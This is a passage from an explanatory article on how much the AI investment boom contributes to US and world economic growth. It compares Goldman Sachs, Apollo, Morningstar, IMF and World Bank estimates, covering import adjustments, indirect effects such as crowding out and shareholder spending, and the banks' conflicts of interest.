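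The other main argument against the subtraction is that it removes American chip designers' margin along with the foreign production. The simplest form of this argument is mistaken. In September 2025, Goldman's economists estimated that AI had raised "true" GDP by $160 billion since 2022, most of it missing from the official figures. Fortune (2025) said the gap arose because a chip counts only when somebody buys the final product, such as a laptop, but the price of an AI server already covers its chips.

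The argument holds for chips that an American company designs and sells abroad, because comparing investment with imports leaves out the designer's margin. Goldman's forecasts indicate the rough size of the correction. Including semiconductors raises its estimate of AI's contribution from 0.1 to 0.3 points in 2026 and from 0.2 to 0.6 points in 2027.

These corrections are large compared with what is left after subtracting imports, but they don't justify using the gross figure. Ignoring imports would credit the United States with Korean memory and Taiwanese assembly as well as American design. Even Goldman's 0.6 points for 2027 is less than half of the rise in AI spending as a share of GDP. An import-adjusted estimate with the margin added back still measures only domestic production, so the argument about margins is a reason to subtract imports more carefully.

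Morningstar also criticizes Goldman's estimate of zero for leaving out data centers' buildings and non-IT equipment, and for ignoring spending on AI services that the national accounts treat as investment in intangible assets. Both belong in a complete estimate, and American workers probably produce a larger share of them than of the servers. Their effect on growth is harder to judge, though Knightley expects data center buildings to add relatively little.

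None of this changes the global total much, because other countries earn the income that economists remove from the American figure.

### Adding the indirect effects

An accounting contribution alone is not enough to test Georgieva's claim. In August 2026, Goldman's economists also estimated the boom's side effects. They counted investment displaced by AI, extra spending by shareholders, and the strain on household budgets from higher prices for electricity and other goods. Together, these effects reduce AI's contribution to American growth in 2026 by about 0.1 percentage points, according to *事关AI支出激增影响，高盛：多头和空头都判断错了* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Subtracting this from Goldman's direct estimate of 0.1 points leaves a contribution of about zero.

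Goldman estimates that AI investment has displaced only a modest amount of other investment. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports that AI borrowing had raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and reduced their investment by perhaps $10 billion. Data centers attract builders from other projects because contractors' margins on them are more than twice as high. But 财联社 reports that data centers were only 9 percent of private construction other than housing, and that a decline in factory building had freed workers at the same time. Companies pay for about two-thirds of the AI services they buy by cutting other spending, which shifts money without changing GDP much.

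Baker sees more displacement. He points to reports of businesses that can't find construction workers, and to the fall in construction other than data centers since the start of 2025. But Knightley attributes part of that fall to the end of a wave of subsidized chip factory construction and, in housing, to high mortgage rates. AI may be part of the reason mortgage rates are high, so the causes are hard to separate.

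By October, Goldman was more worried about interest rates. Lichtenberg reports that long-term rates in developed economies had risen by about 1 percentage point since early 2026. Hatzius blamed large government deficits and AI-linked borrowing, and estimated that the rise would eventually reduce GDP by 0.6 percent if it lasted. This doesn't conflict with the August estimate of 0.05 points, which covered only the extra cost that AI debt imposes on other companies. But if AI borrowing caused a third of the general rise in rates, the eventual loss would be 0.2 percent of GDP, twice Goldman's estimate of AI's direct contribution for 2026.

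Shareholders' spending is the largest indirect effect in the other direction. Hatzius estimates that gains from AI stocks added 0.4 percentage points to American consumer spending growth over the past year, worth 0.25 percent of GDP. This is more than twice the direct contribution Goldman finds. He expects the effect to shrink over the next year, and faster if AI shares keep falling.

Knightley's estimate is higher. American households' financial assets rose from $109 trillion when ChatGPT was released in late 2022 to $142 trillion in mid-2026. He assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each dollar gained, which gives about $500 billion in extra spending. That averages $144 billion a year over the 14 quarters, or 0.44 percent of GDP.

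This calculation attributes the whole rise in household wealth to AI, although stock markets also rose before ChatGPT and for other reasons. It also treats a level of spending as growth. The 0.44 could still be right as a contribution to growth if households spend the 1.5 cents every year, as economists usually assume. Their extra spending would then have climbed steadily to $500 billion a year, adding about 0.4 points to growth each year.

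Central banks could cancel much of this growth by raising interest rates to offset the extra demand. Morningstar points out that AI's main effect may then be higher rates instead of higher GDP, at least until AI makes workers more productive.

### Estimates for the world economy

No bank is known to have published an estimate of AI investment's contribution to world growth, but Goldman's spending forecasts give a rough substitute. Goldman expects AI investment to rise from 0.9 percent of world GDP in 2026 to 1.3 percent in 2027 and 1.4 percent in 2028. If world GDP in dollars grows by 5 percent a year, that spending would rise by almost 0.5 percent of GDP in 2027 and by less than 0.2 percent in 2028.

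These figures include price increases, so the contributions to real growth could be smaller. They also use market exchange rates, so they can't be compared with the IMF's 3.1 percent. Still, they show how quickly AI investment's support for growth could fade. On Goldman's path, AI investment is higher in 2028 than in any earlier year, yet it adds less than half as much to growth as in 2027.

The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), a box in its June 2026 *Global Economic Prospects*, deals mainly with AI's effect on productivity over the next decade. In it, Ayhan Kose and Kersten Stamm say that AI is likely to boost growth in the near term mainly through investment, especially in advanced economies, but they don't estimate that boost.

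They look instead at potential growth, the fastest rate an economy can sustain without rising inflation. World potential growth fell from 3.6 percent a year in the 2000s to 2.8 percent in the 2010s, and they expect about 2.2 percent in the 2020s. Weaker productivity growth accounts for more than 40 percent of the slowdown. Other causes include weaker investment and slower growth of the workforce.

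Their method is a production function, a formula that relates output to labor, capital and productivity. In its usual form,

$$\text{output growth} = \text{productivity growth} + \alpha \times \text{capital growth} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{labor growth}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra workers and machines don't explain. In the formula, an extra 0.6 points of productivity growth adds 0.6 points to output growth.

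Kose and Stamm assume that productivity would grow about 0.8 percent a year without AI. They consider three scenarios that run from 2026 to 2039. The last column adds the gain in each scenario to potential growth of 2.2 percent. These totals are approximate because the growth rate without AI may change in the 2030s.

| World Bank scenario | Extra productivity growth (points a year) | Approximate potential growth (percent a year) |
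|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of existing studies | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Optimistic studies | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| A repeat of the fastest decade of productivity growth on record | about 1.9 | 4.1 |

Only the last scenario takes growth above its average in the 2000s. Published estimates go even lower, down to the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add just 0.07 points a year to productivity growth. For comparison, the box cites estimates that electrification added about 0.9 points a year in Europe, and information technology about 0.5 points.

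Kose and Stamm call the scenarios illustrative upper bounds. They assume the same productivity gains in rich and poor countries, although low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent of the world's data center capacity. In an older forecast that allows for such differences, Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 0.4 points to growth in the United States by 2034, 0.3 points in other developed economies and 0.2 points in the more advanced emerging ones.

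The World Bank's scenarios most resemble the IMF's estimates of what AI could add to growth if it makes workers more productive, such as the January estimate of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year. The scenarios can't be used to test Georgieva's statement about 2026 because their production function leaves out the demand that a building boom creates, the trade in hardware and the cost of the data centers.

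The IMF's economists followed hardware exports to Asia, compared growth with their forecasts, and modeled a crash, none of which the banks' American estimates cover. But the banks, unlike Georgieva, state how many percentage points AI investment adds to growth, so other economists can dispute the figure.

### What the banks stand to gain

Many of the institutions that publish these estimates earn money from the AI boom. Investment banks collect fees when technology companies sell bonds and shares, and AI companies have been borrowing heavily. Apollo manages money for investors and lends to companies. Goldman's estimate that AI contributes 0.1 points appears on a page run by its wealth management business, which invites readers there to discuss their AI investments with an adviser.

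Goldman Sachs's estimates of AI investment's effect on GDP are among the lowest available, even though the bank finances data centers and might be expected to exaggerate their importance. A low estimate doesn't hurt its business, because investors care about profits, and AI companies can be profitable however little their spending adds to American GDP. Goldman has also reported its strategists' view that analysts' forecasts of AI spending in 2027 are probably too low.

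Slok isn't always positive about AI, either. In October, a few weeks before he published the 65 percent figure, he wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. The day after he published it, he argued that high-quality corporate debt looked attractive compared with shares. That advice suits his firm, which has a large lending business, but it doesn't depend on whether AI accounts for 65 percent of growth or 20 percent.

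The more practical problem is that outsiders often can't repeat a bank's calculation. Soto and colleagues published their formula and data, so a reader who thinks they subtract too few imports can adjust the weight and see how the result changes.
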